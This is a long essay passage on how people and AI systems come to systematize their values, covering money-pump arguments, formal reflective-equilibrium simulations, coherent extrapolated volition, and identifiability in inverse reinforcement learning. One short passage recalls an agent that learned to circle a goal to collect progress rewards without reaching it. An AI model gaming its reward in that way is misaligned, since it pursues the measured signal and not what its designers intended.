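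An ideal agent would always remember that the economy was a means. Ruthenis thinks people forget, and that the more they reason at large scales, the more they value the large things for themselves. He says this is how someone drifts from deontology to utilitarianism and comes to love humanity for itself. His explanation closely resembles Mill's account of the miser, who first wants money for what it can buy and later loves it for itself.

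Ngo agreed that forgetting probably plays a part, but he thought a different process mattered more. People's original values are often not well defined, and systematizing them supplies a definition. Before Darwin, people had a vague idea, mixed up with theology, that organisms suited their surroundings. After Darwin, they saw that this idea hadn't made much sense, and they replaced it rather than keeping it and using the new one as a shortcut. The rule against lying is similarly vague. If Maya has been in her room all day, the rule doesn't settle whether it is a lie to tell the husband, truthfully, "I haven't seen her today." A woman who cares about welfare doesn't need to decide whether that counts as a lie.

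Ruthenis objected that people whose rules clash hesitate but still act, so he would represent two rules as two utility functions and have the person maximize the sum. If lying to the husband loses 3 points of honesty and exposing Maya loses 8 points of protection, the woman lies. Ngo answered that this misdescribes deontologists, who reject such sums on principle. He gave the trolley problem as a case where their rules support conflicting lines of reasoning. He also argued that the sum only shifts the problem to how to set the numbers.

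Ngo seems right about the numbers. Rules seldom clash, so ordinary behaviour hardly constrains these weights, just as it hardly constrains the extra weight that someone might give to killing. But this doesn't show that she must adopt a simpler value, since she could pick a pair of weights and keep her rules.

Another commenter asked why an undefined clash is a problem, since people often follow whichever feeling is stronger at the time. The commenter suggested other reasons why people simplify their morals. One is that people can reason explicitly only about fairly simple principles. Moral philosophers may also gain status from simple theories, and other people may want to show their neighbours that they hold the approved values. People may also prefer simple values because simplicity works well in science, though it may not work well for values.

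Ngo and Ruthenis also disagreed about an example in which someone wants a particular gear to keep turning, then learns that it drives a piston. Afterwards, the person cares about whichever gear drives the piston and wouldn't mind if a mechanic swapped the original for a copy. Ngo considers this a change of value, from a physical object to a function. Ruthenis thinks the person has only found out what they already wanted, because they had never considered a swap before. The person's earlier behaviour can't show which view is right, for the same reason that the vain man's childhood can't show whether he always wanted status.

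Kaj Sotala, another commenter, distinguished working out an explicit principle from letting one's judgment adjust. A deontologist can settle a clash by adding a special case, such as "in this situation, rule X wins over rule Y", or by following a gut feeling. Each decision shifts the boundary between the rules slightly, so the rules change. In *Morality seems like the domain where humans have the strongest instinct to systematize our preferences*, Sotala compares this to chess, quoting the player Josh Waitzkin. A beginner learns fixed values for the pieces, then later finds that rooks and bishops work together better than rooks and knights, but that a queen and knight tend to beat a queen and bishop. Eventually the player sees these patterns and their exceptions at a glance. The woman could likewise become good at knowing whom to lie to without ever being able to say what those people have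 in common.

A reader objected that chess has one correct systematization, which is to win the game. Sotala replied that the learning works the same way whether the feedback is a lost game or a feeling that things turned out badly. The mechanism may be the same, but a chess player with bad judgment will lose games, while someone who judges their lies by their own feelings may never be corrected. So two people who started with the same three rules could become equally confident experts and still disagree.

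Some people may announce a new value without replacing the old ones. One commenter suspected that many self-described hardcore utilitarians have a "somewhat confused verbal part" that conflicts with the rest of them. Another thought that anyone who follows a simplified statement of their values when it conflicts with their real ones will probably feel bad about it. If the woman praises the dull novel for the sake of her friend's welfare and then lies awake feeling guilty, she may still value honesty, or the guilt could be a habit that remains after she has stopped valuing it.

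### Money pumps

Someone who never reconciles their rules might be easy to exploit. Suppose the woman is choosing between three jobs. Job A would require telling small lies to customers, job B breaking a promise to her present employer, and job C letting down a friend. She compares them in pairs and follows her feelings. She would rather break a promise than lie, rather let down a friend than break a promise, and rather lie than let down a friend.

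She has accepted job A when a recruiter offers to move her to job B for $100. She prefers B, so she pays. She then pays $100 to move from B to C, and another $100 to move from C back to A. She now has the job she started with and $300 less, and she would lose another $300 each time she repeated the trades. Philosophers call such a series of trades a *money pump*.

The recruiter gives her a good reason to get rid of the cycle. But any of the six rankings would remove it just as effectively as a concern for welfare, so the threat of exploitation does not favour one broad value over three ranked rules.

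Writers on AI safety have often made a stronger claim, that an agent can avoid exploitation only if it acts as though it were maximizing expected utility. The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023) looked up the theorems that they cite for this and concluded in *There are no coherence theorems* that none of them says so. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, states that we can represent an agent as maximizing expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four conditions:

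- Completeness: for any two options, it prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance of X to the same chance of Y, when the alternative outcome is the same in both gambles.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse.

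The theorem alone doesn't show that an agent who violates its conditions can be exploited. That requires money-pump arguments, which depend on further assumptions about how the agent chooses. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Johan Gustafsson considers his arguments compelling for the first three conditions but makes a weaker claim for Continuity. This matters to the woman because a strict ranking violates Continuity. If honesty always comes first, any chance of a lie, however small, is worse than a broken promise.

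Thornley concentrates on Completeness because Gustafsson's arguments for the other conditions assume it. An agent can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent. Thornley's example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If someone were indifferent, they would prefer the egg once a dollar was added to it. If they still have no preference, they have what he calls a *preferential gap*. The woman may have such a gap between breaking a promise and letting down a friend.

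Gaps in people's preferences are easy to overlook if they have to answer every question. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that the usual way of collecting human preferences to train AI systems is flawed because people can't answer that two options are incomparable. It adds that forcing an answer can make a fully rational person look less than rational. *Utility Engineering* (2025), which studies the preferences of language models, calls complete and transitive preferences "coherent" because they lack internal contradiction. But preferences can be incomplete without being contradictory, as when someone can't choose between the egg and the album.

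She can still lose money. Suppose she owns the egg and $100, and a dealer offers her the album in exchange for both. She has no preference either way, so she might accept. The dealer then offers her the egg alone in exchange for the album. Again she has no preference, and if she accepts, she has the egg back but has lost the $100.

Thornley points out that nothing in her preferences forces her to make both trades. She can follow a policy of never choosing anything she likes less than something she has already turned down. After giving up the egg with $100, she won't take the egg alone, so she keeps the album. Thornley shows that this policy never makes her act against her preferences if her strict preferences are transitive, she knows what trades are coming, and she can plan ahead.

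She would refuse this trade only because of what she gave up earlier, so her refusal isn't simply an acquired preference for the album over the bare egg. If she had inherited the album, she could still accept the bare egg for it.

John Wentworth and David Lorell (2023) argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that gaps are costly even if nobody exploits them. They imagine choosing a pizza together, with these utilities:

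| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

Occasionally someone offers to swap their pizza for another chosen at random, and either man can veto the swap. John vetoes swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. They can therefore miss the route from mushroom through anchovy to pepperoni, even though both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

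Wentworth and Lorell propose a contract in which John gives up his veto with some probability and David gives up his with another. The two men set these probabilities so that they get anchovy as often as before, pepperoni more often, and mushroom less often. If this moves a tenth of the total probability from mushroom to pepperoni, each man gains 0.1 on average. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that any system with such gaps has a reason to fill them, and that once it has done so it will maximize some utility function. The woman's three rules resemble a committee with vetoes, so the argument should apply to her too.

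Thornley replied in a comment that *Why Not Subagents?* had considered only one way of choosing with incomplete preferences, a "myopic veto rule". Sami Petersen (2023) then gave a formal version of the defence in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. Under his rule, the agent compares whole plans and picks any acceptable one, provided that no other acceptable plan previously beat it outright. He proves that an agent following this rule avoids foreseeable losses, even under uncertainty. He also argues that the gaps in the agent's preferences don't gradually close. His example is a mule that can't compare hay with water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have set off towards the water. In a comment on the paper, a critic objected that the rule only makes the agent settle its preferences at the start instead of later.

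Even if Wentworth and Lorell are right, the woman's three rules don't determine her values. Their contract fills the gaps partly at random, so the same rules could produce different utility functions on different days. Each would protect her from the dealer, but none would match what she wanted before better than the others.

### Education and culture

If exploitation doesn't force people to simplify their values, some may do it because they learned to. Ngo says people have a stronger urge to systematize their morals than, say, their taste in food. Sotala qualifies this, suggesting it holds at least for modern, educated Westerners, and quotes the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's *The Righteous Mind* as evidence.

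For his doctoral research, Haidt told people stories about harmless but offensive acts and asked whether anyone had done wrong. In one, a family eats its dog. In another, a man has sex with a dead chicken before eating it. His twelve groups of participants included students at the University of Pennsylvania and working-class adults he recruited outside a McDonald's a few blocks away. The students readily explained their judgments, but the working-class adults often paused and stared at him when he asked why something was wrong.

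The students were as likely as the other groups to say that seeing these things would bother them. But they were the only group that often set this feeling aside and judged the act permissible, and the only one in which a majority, 73 percent, could tolerate the chicken story. One said, "It's his chicken, he's eating it, nobody is getting hurt". The groups seem to have had the same reaction but interpreted it differently. The students treated their disgust much as a phobic person might treat a fear of harmless spiders.

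This is some evidence that whether people base morality on harm alone varies with education, but students also differ from people outside a McDonald's in age, income and practice at answering a researcher's questions. We also can't tell from the stories what a student would do if honesty caused harm. A student who doesn't condemn the man in the chicken story might still refuse to lie to Maya's husband.

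Haidt connects the students' answers with a 2010 review of dozens of studies, in which Joe Henrich, Steve Heine and Ara Norenzayan found that people from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies are psychologically unusual. Haidt argues that such people see a world of separate objects and tend to produce moral systems based on universal rules, whereas the *Analects* of Confucius collects sayings and stories about the duties of particular relationships, which nobody could reduce to a single rule. A son who learns his duties this way might see no need to derive them from anything.

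Wanting a system also doesn't determine which system people adopt. Sotala quotes the writer David Chapman, who argues that religious fundamentalism is modern in wanting a system. People in a traditional culture do what is customary without a chain of reasons. Fundamentalists give reasons and trace them all back to scripture, for example by saying that nobody may eat shrimp because Leviticus forbids it. A woman who learned to justify rules in this way might combine her three rules into obedience to God, and would then need to find out whether God permits lying to a violent husband.

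## Simulated reasoners who revise their principles

A woman who derives all her rules from obedience to God may find that scripture forbids every lie and still be certain that she should lie to Maya's husband. She could then give up the principle, read scripture differently, or decide to tell him the truth. Philosophers call the goal of such revisions *reflective equilibrium*, a state in which a person has adjusted their principles and their judgments about particular cases until they fit together.

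*Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?* (Beisbart and Brun, 2024) credits the method of reflective equilibrium to Nelson Goodman, who used it to justify rules of inference. John Rawls later named it and used it in ethics to defend his theory of justice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that judgments are the views a person actually holds, whether about single cases or broad standards. Principles are proposed summaries of those views. For example, "Do whatever helps people most" is a judgment if someone already believes it, and a principle if they are testing how many of their other beliefs it covers.

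In reflective equilibrium, a person revises their moral judgments and principles until they fit together. Someone who did this with all their moral judgments would end up with something close to a whole value system. Rawls asked whether everyone would end up with the same one, but declined to guess. Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, reviews critics who think they would not. Some say that people who start with different views will keep them. Others say that even one person could reach different results, depending on the order of their revisions. The harshest critics conclude that the method could justify almost anything.

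### A formal model

Both sides long argued from loose descriptions of the method, so neither could show how often people would end up in different places. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equlibrium Precise*, therefore wrote a version that a computer can run. A topic in their model is a fixed list of sentences and their negations, with a set of arguments that determine which sentences imply which others. A simulated reasoner has two things:

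- Its *commitments* are the sentences it currently accepts. They can't include both a sentence and its negation, but they may conflict in less obvious ways.
- Its *theory* is a set of sentences that serve as principles. These must be fully consistent, and everything that follows from them is the theory's *content*.

The program scores each combination of commitments and theory in three ways. *Account* measures how closely the commitments match the theory's content. *Systematicity* measures how few principles the theory needs for the content it has. *Faithfulness* measures how well the commitments preserve the reasoner's initial ones. The last two resemble Ngo's simplicity and conservatism.

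Suppose a topic has N sentences, not counting negations. Let a be the number of mismatches between commitments and theory, and f the number of starting commitments that the reasoner has dropped or reversed. If the theory has p principles and its content has q sentences, the scores are

A = 1 − (a/N)², S = 1 − ((p − 1)/q)², F = 1 − (f/N)².

A commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply adds 1 to a. A consequence of the theory that the reasoner has not yet accepted adds only 0.3. New commitments don't reduce faithfulness. The total score is

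Z = α_A × A + α_S × S + α_F × F,

where the three weights add up to 1.

An example with invented numbers shows what the weights do. A topic has ten sentences, and the woman is considering two theories that each settle all ten. One is a single principle about everyone's welfare, which contradicts four of her starting commitments, and the other is a set of four separate rules, which contradicts none. She could also adopt the welfare principle but revise only three of the four conflicting commitments, perhaps because she still thinks she should tell her friend the truth about the dull novel. The first set of weights in the table comes from the examples of Beisbart and colleagues, and the second is one that Freivogel later tried.

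| System | A | S | F | Total with weights 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | Total with weights 0.46, 0.10, 0.44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare, all four commitments revised | 1 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.984 | 0.930 |
| Welfare, one old commitment kept | 0.99 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.988 | 0.956 |
| Four rules | 1 | 0.91 | 1 | 0.951 | 0.991 |

She should adopt the welfare principle under the first weights, which favour systematicity, but keep her four rules under the second, which give faithfulness much more influence. Her starting commitments don't determine which weights to use. Beisbart and colleagues suggest that the method itself might require particular weights, that the right weights might depend on the topic, or that each person might choose their own. They note that in the last case the method provides little specific guidance and may seem arbitrary.

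The middle row shows that a perfect fit doesn't always get the highest score. Because the formula squares the mismatches, a single one barely lowers the score, and with the first weights the woman scores highest by keeping one judgment that contradicts her theory. Beisbart and colleagues therefore call a result a *full equilibrium* only if it has the highest possible score for its starting point and its commitments match the theory's content exactly.

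The simulated reasoner picks the best theory for its starting commitments, then the best commitments for that theory, and repeats these two steps until nothing changes. It doesn't search through every combination of theory and commitments. If several options tie, the program picks one at random. Beisbart and colleagues prove that the score never falls and that the process always ends.

One of their examples uses seven sentences to show how two incompatible theories can tie. Sentence 1 implies sentences 3, 4 and 5 and rules out sentence 6. Sentence 2 implies sentences 5, 6 and 7 and rules out sentence 4. A reasoner begins by accepting sentences 3 to 7, so sentences 1 and 2 would each explain three of its commitments and contradict one.

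In the example run, the reasoner first adopts the second and third sentences as its principles and accepts whatever follows from them. It then drops the third sentence from its theory, because one principle is simpler than two, and later from its commitments, because the theory no longer implies it. It ends up believing the second sentence and its consequences. But at the first step, another pair of principles would have scored equally well, and a different random choice could have led the reasoner to the first sentence instead. The tie disappears if the reasoner starts out rejecting the sixth sentence, because the first sentence then fits better.

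Beisbart and colleagues also ran the program from 500 random sets of starting commitments. In 95 percent of these runs, the reasoner reached the highest possible score, and three quarters of those end points were full equilibria. When they varied the weights instead, the figures fell to 88 and 65 percent.

### How often the reasoners agreed

Freivogel used the same model to test the critics' claims on a larger scale. He generated 13,000 random sets of arguments about seven sentences and paired each with two random sets of starting commitments, for 26,000 starting points. He used weights of 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness because these often led to full equilibria. When options tied, he followed every branch.

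Of the 26,000 starting points, 13,621 led to at least one full equilibrium, and 10,440 of these (77 percent) led to exactly one. In 2,444 pairs of reasoners with different starting commitments, each reasoner had exactly one full equilibrium, but only 648 of these pairs (27 percent) had the same one. Starting commitments therefore caused far more of the variety than the ties did.

Reflection still brought the reasoners somewhat closer together. The share of pairs with compatible commitments, meaning that someone could accept both sets without contradiction, rose from 7 percent to 31 percent. This rise is partly an artefact, because many reasoners started with contradictions within their own set of commitments, and such a set isn't compatible with any other. A reasoner that fixes its own contradictions can become compatible with others without moving towards them.

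Reflection also made about one in six of the initially compatible pairs incompatible. In these cases, any theory that covered both sets of commitments would have been unsystematic, so each reasoner chose a more systematic theory that contradicted the other's.

Freivogel then took 30 sets of arguments and tried all 2,186 possible sets of starting commitments for each. In a typical case, 870 of them led to a full equilibrium, but there were only 22 different equilibria, so many starting points shared a result. However, in all 30 cases, every sentence appeared in at least one equilibrium and its negation in another, so a person could defend any particular sentence by choosing suitable starting commitments.

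He repeated both experiments with other weights.

| Weights for account, systematicity and faithfulness | Starting points with only one full equilibrium | Pairs that agreed | Typical number of different equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | 83% | 34% | 16 |
| 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | 77% | 27% | 22 |
| 0.46, 0.10, 0.44 | 78% | 15% | 55 |

Reasoners who cared more about systematicity agreed more often, and Freivogel thinks critics of the method have underestimated this effect. But these reasoners agreed because few theories were simple enough for them, which doesn't make those theories more accurate or closer to what anyone believed at the start.

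These percentages are weak evidence of how often real people would agree. The sentences had no content, and Freivogel left nearly half of the starting points in the first experiment out of the comparisons because they never led to a full equilibrium. Real topics are also much larger. He mentions a philosopher's attempt to justify a precautionary principle this way, which involved more than a hundred elements. He expects more ties and end points in such cases.

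His reasoners also never talk to each other. Talking might help real people agree, but another model gives less reason to expect that. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) simulated a community whose members were each guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. Even with many constraints on how members deliberated, the community rarely settled on a small number of equilibria.

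### Whether several end points are a problem

Whether this variety matters depends on what people want reflection to achieve. Freivogel wants reflection to justify people's views, and he concludes that two people can be justified in holding different ones. This reassures the woman if she only wants to defend her values. But it wouldn't help her and her sister decide what to tell Maya's husband if both are in equilibrium and still disagree.

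Ruthenis asks only that each possible result fairly represent what the person wanted, but *Value Formation* also gives a reason to doubt that it will. He thinks people take shortcuts when working out their values, and may adopt a religion, philosophy or ideology that claims to have the answers already. Their final values may then have little to do with the urges they started from. For an AI, his standard is whether humanity survives, and he warns that even if its developers chose its initial tendencies well, only some of the value systems it could build from them might meet that standard.

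The stakes are similar in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), which proposes that a superintelligent AI should work out what humanity would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had matured further together. In its simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so a helper who cares about what Fred wants has a reason not to simply hand him box A.

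Most questions about what someone would want are harder, and Yudkowsky introduces two terms for what can go wrong:

- *Spread* is uncertainty about what the person would want. Fred might have a 30 percent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things that nobody can predict.
- *Muddle* is self-contradiction. Fred might not want a banana if he got one, but complain if he didn't.

In Yudkowsky's terms, the reasoner facing a tie between two theories has *spread*, because its final values depend on a random choice. The woman would be *muddled* if she regretted lying to the husband whenever she lied and regretted telling him the truth whenever she told it. Two reasoners who each settle on a different theory can both avoid these problems, but their wishes lack *coherence*, which requires strong agreement between many people.

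Where humanity's future wishes have a lot of spread, Yudkowsky wants the AI to leave the options open and wait for people to decide. If there is too much spread and muddle overall, it should stop safely, in a way that everyone can see. He also thinks it should need less certainty to prevent something than to bring something about. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that, for reasons we can't yet understand, we would value cheesecake enormously if we matured far beyond what we are now. That probably justifies stopping people from destroying the cheesecakes we have, but it doesn't justify filling everyone's life with cheesecake now.

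Waiting is a sensible response to spread if the options will still be there later. It helps the woman less, because the husband is already at the door. Yudkowsky also calls spread and muddle ad hoc, and he acknowledges a problem that waiting can't solve. Programmers would have to give the AI an initial definition of what people would want, which the AI could then use to look for a better one. Different initial definitions might all lead to the same final definition, or to several, each acceptable by its own standard.

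### Choosing how to reflect

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that if there are no moral truths independent of what people value, a mind that reflects on its values could end up with many different ones, limited by little besides coherence and its starting point. In an earlier essay, he examines the popular view that people should value whatever an idealized version of them would value. The view is meant to explain how someone can be wrong about their own values, but it works only if there is a right way to idealize that person.

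Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This being shows him its favourite world, in which tiny mirrors bounce light in complicated patterns. It says that the patterns are a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious, and that it would be a terrible mistake to create a world of happy puppies instead. Carlsmith can't tell whether the being has discovered something precious or gone badly wrong.

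He gives a more ordinary example, a novel that turns its readers into egoists without telling them anything false. An altruist learns that it would have this effect on her too. If her idealized self has read everything, including this novel, then the altruist should apparently value only her own interests. But she might regard the novel as a form of brainwashing, in which case her idealized self shouldn't read it. If she did read it, she would think it had helped her see the truth.

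She could try to settle this by insisting on full information, which would prevent mistakes like Fred's. But people usually want idealization to resolve conflicts between their values as well, and facts alone may not do that. She could rely on her present views about how to reflect, but these may be vague or contradict each other. Or she could ask her idealized self, but she would first have to know which one. Carlsmith concludes that people have to decide for themselves how much authority to give these imaginary selves. The weights in the formal model, which determine how far a person may move from their starting commitments, require a similar decision, because using the model to choose them would already require weights.

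### The case for convergence

Moral realists, who think some things are valuable whatever anyone thinks of them, have an answer to Carlsmith. He points out that a good judge of the time is someone whose judgment matches the actual time. If there are independent facts about value, people can assess ways of reflecting by the same standard. Two people in incompatible equilibria can't both be right, however coherent each person's views are. A realist can therefore accept all of Freivogel's results and conclude that reaching equilibrium isn't enough to make someone right. A realist can also expect people to agree more as they correct their mistakes, as astronomers do.

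The formal model treats all starting commitments as equally credible. Freivogel says that accounting for differences in credibility could narrow the outcomes, which would help the realist. If some moral judgments are more reliable than others, reasoners who gave the reliable ones more weight should move towards each other. But they would need to identify them, and people who disagree about lying may also disagree about which judgments are reliable. Yudkowsky also left room for realism. He wrote that if a moral argument were so compelling that every open-minded person had to accept it, his AI would find it, though he didn't expect this to happen.

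People might also converge without any independent moral truth, because they have similar bodies, genes and brains and learn from each other in similar ways. Freivogel's simulations modestly support this idea, since reasoners with more similar starting commitments tended to end up with more similar views. But in almost a quarter of the cases where a single starting point led to any equilibrium, it led to several, so similarity alone doesn't guarantee one result.

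Carlsmith grants that people have a lot in common but calls the idea that they would converge on reflection a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". He compares classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, with negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. They often think alike and belong to the same blogging communities. But if each group could remake the universe, classical utilitarians would fill it with bliss, while negative utilitarians would leave it empty.

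Similar values can also bring people into conflict. Carlsmith notes that human values are often selfish, or partial to family and community. If Bob wants good things for Bob and Sally wants good things for Sally, they have the same kind of value but will still fight over the last place on a boat. Reflection might make them more impartial, but that prediction also needs evidence.

How much moral agreement people need depends on what they will use it for. Carlsmith quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to train lines that run together through the middle of a city and then end on opposite sides of the map. Utilitarians, religious believers and defenders of strict rules all agree that people should give to charity and shouldn't steal from the poor. Their disagreements in more extreme cases may not matter to neighbours who only have to live together, but they would matter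 a great deal to anyone building an AI that was going to follow one of those systems to its final conclusions.

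## A robot whose behaviour fits many goals

An AI's builders could let it work out what people want by watching what they do, instead of choosing a moral system for it to follow. Computer scientists call this kind of inference *inverse reinforcement learning*. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a *reward function*, which scores states or actions, and looks for behaviour that earns a high total. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from behaviour. Benson-Tilsen compares reading a purpose into one's own past to inverse reinforcement learning on oneself, and the mathematics is the same whether the behaviour is one's own or someone else's.

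A very simple robot can show the difficulty. It moves along a corridor of four cells, A, B, C and D, from left to right, and at each step it presses a left or a right button. If it presses towards a wall, it stays where it is. Wherever we put it down, it always presses right, even after it reaches D.

### Three goals in one corridor

The robot might be after the last cell, it might like walking right, or it might want to get away from the left end. We can write these goals as three reward functions:

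- 1 for every step that ends in D
- 1 for every press of the right button, even against the wall
- −1 for every step that ends in A

Suppose the robot has a discount rate of γ = 0.9, so each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.9. A reward of 1 at every step is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Always pressing right is optimal if the robot can never gain by pressing left once and then returning to right. Each entry in the table gives the total discounted reward for always pressing right, followed by the total for pressing left once first.

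| Where the robot is | Reward for D | Reward for pressing right | Penalty for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.1 / 7.29 | 10 / 9 | 0 / −1 |
| B | 9 / 7.29 | 10 / 9 | 0 / −1 |
| C | 10 / 8.1 | 10 / 9 | 0 / 0 |
| D | 10 / 9 | 10 / 9 | 0 / 0 |

For example, suppose a robot in B gets its reward in D. If it presses right, it reaches D on its second step, so its total is 0.9 × 10 = 9. If it presses left first, it reaches D on its fourth step, and its total is 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29.

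Pressing left never does better than pressing right. For a robot that only avoids A, pressing left in C or D does as well as pressing right, but always pressing right is still one of its best options. All three rewards therefore make the observed behaviour optimal.

Now suppose an engineer moves cell D to the other end, so that the order is D, A, B, C.

| Where the robot starts | Reward for D | Reward for pressing right | Penalty for A |
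|---|---|---|---|
| B | Goes left, through A, to D | Goes right | Goes right |
| D | Presses left against the wall, to stay | Goes right | Presses left against the wall, to keep out of A |

Two starting points in the new corridor are enough to tell the three goals apart. Watching the robot longer in the old corridor would not have helped, because we already knew what it did in every cell there.

### Why there is no unique answer

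Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell worked out the general form of this check in 2000. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate it for rewards that depend only on the state. If π is the observed behaviour and R lists the reward of each state, then π is optimal for R if and only if, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

Here P_π contains the probabilities of moving between states under the observed behaviour, and P_a contains the corresponding probabilities if the agent takes action a instead. I is the identity matrix, and (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the total discounted reward from each state under the observed behaviour. The inequality therefore requires the observed action to lead somewhere at least as good as action a does.

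For the corridor, this gives four inequalities in four unknown numbers. One of them requires D to be worth at least as much as C. Inequalities like these exclude many rewards but almost never leave only one. If two rewards satisfy them, any mixture of the two does too. The robot might therefore care about D, the right button and keeping out of A all at once, in any proportions. A reward of zero everywhere also satisfies them, because walking right is then as good as any other action.

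Some of this variety is only a difference in units, like counting money in dollars or cents. Amin and Singh note that rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 lead to the same choices in every environment as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. They call this *representational* unidentifiability. When two sets of rewards would lead to different choices in some other environment, they call the ambiguity *experimental*, because a further experiment could remove it.

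### A bonus that changes nothing

Another kind of difference between rewards never affects what an agent should do, even though it looks substantial. It came up because designers often want to reward a learning agent for progress, since a robot that gets no reward until it reaches D may take a long time to find it.

Rewarding progress can easily go wrong. If the only reward is 1 for each cell the robot moves to the right, walking from A to D earns a total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. Pacing back and forth between A and B earns 1 on every other step, for a discounted total of about 5.26. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) recall a real case from 1998, in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for steering a bicycle closer to a goal. The agent learned to ride in circles around the goal without reaching it.

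In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell found a bonus that avoids this problem. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, and adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for every step from s to s′. This is *potential shaping*. To see why it is safe, take any route s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and add up the discounted bonuses:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and later terms cancel in the same way. After n steps, only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) is left. Because γ is less than 1, γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks towards zero, so the bonuses add up to −Φ(s₀). This total depends only on where the agent starts, so it changes the value of every plan by the same amount and the best plan remains the best.

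In the corridor, let the potentials of A, B, C and D be 0, 1, 2 and 3. The three steps from A to D give bonuses of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and every later step against the wall gives a penalty of 0.3. With discounting, these add up to 0.9 + 0.72 + 0.567 − 2.187 = 0. Pacing between A and B also adds up to 0, because the step back to A gives a penalty of 1, which discounts to 0.9 and cancels the bonus for the step to B.

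The derivation didn't use the layout, so the bonus is just as harmless after the engineer moves D. A robot that wants D and a robot that also cares about progress in exactly this way will always act alike. Both rewards are valid readings of the robot's behaviour, and they are compatible, just as a rule against killing is compatible with its exact restatement as a ranking of outcomes.

The bonus depends on the discount rate. Suppose a designer calculates it with γ = 0.9 but the robot discounts at 0.5. The terms no longer cancel completely, and 0.4 × Φ(s′) is left over at every step. The robot then effectively earns an extra 0.4 for arriving in B, 0.8 in C and 1.2 in D. So if we watch a patient robot and an impatient one with the same reward, we might detect a difference that we couldn't see from the patient one alone.

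### Watching in more places

Amin and Singh asked how much an experimenter could learn about an agent's rewards by choosing its environments. In one of their examples, an agent on a grid always takes a shortest path to square x, and some of these paths pass through another square, y. The agent may care only about x, or it may also like y a little. The experimenter can find out which by moving the walls. If the agent goes to y whenever x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, the experimenter also learns roughly how the two rewards compare.

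An experimenter who can rearrange the world at will needs few experiments. They first let the agent choose between staying in one state and moving to another, for many pairs of states at once. Each round halves the number of candidates for the best state, so the corridor would take two rounds. They find the worst state in the same way. They then let the agent choose between staying in another state, such as C, and taking a gamble between the best and worst states. If the agent is indifferent when the gamble has a 70 percent chance of the best state, C is worth 0.7 on a scale from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best. The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states and of the precision required.

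Amin and Singh also simulated agents in mazes of 100 squares, where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. For the best method that used only one maze, the largest error in any square's estimated value averaged more than 5, which is over half the difference between the best square and an empty one.

Their theory assumes that rewards belong to states, so it doesn't cover a robot that likes pressing the right-hand button wherever it leads. An experimenter who let this robot choose between cells would conclude that it preferred whichever cell that button led to, and would notice the mistake only after swapping the buttons.

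Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, also allow rewards for actions. They study agents that usually choose the better action, and do so more often when its advantage is larger. Formally, such an agent maximizes its reward plus a bonus, of weight λ, for varying its choices. How often it chooses each action therefore gives information about its reward. With λ = 1, a robot that gets 1 for pressing right would press right 73 percent of the time in every cell. A robot that gets −1 for ending a step in A would press right about 84 percent of the time in B but only 54 percent in D, which is far from A.

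Even the exact percentages don't settle the matter in one environment. With four cells and two buttons, the reward function consists of eight numbers. The robot's behaviour provides only four, because the percentages for left and right in each cell must add up to 100. The other four are free. Cao and colleagues prove that for any function v that assigns a number to each state, the reward

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′)

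produces exactly the behaviour π. The sum runs over the states s′ to which the action might lead, and T gives their probabilities. The last two terms have the same form as the shaping bonus, with v in place of −Φ.

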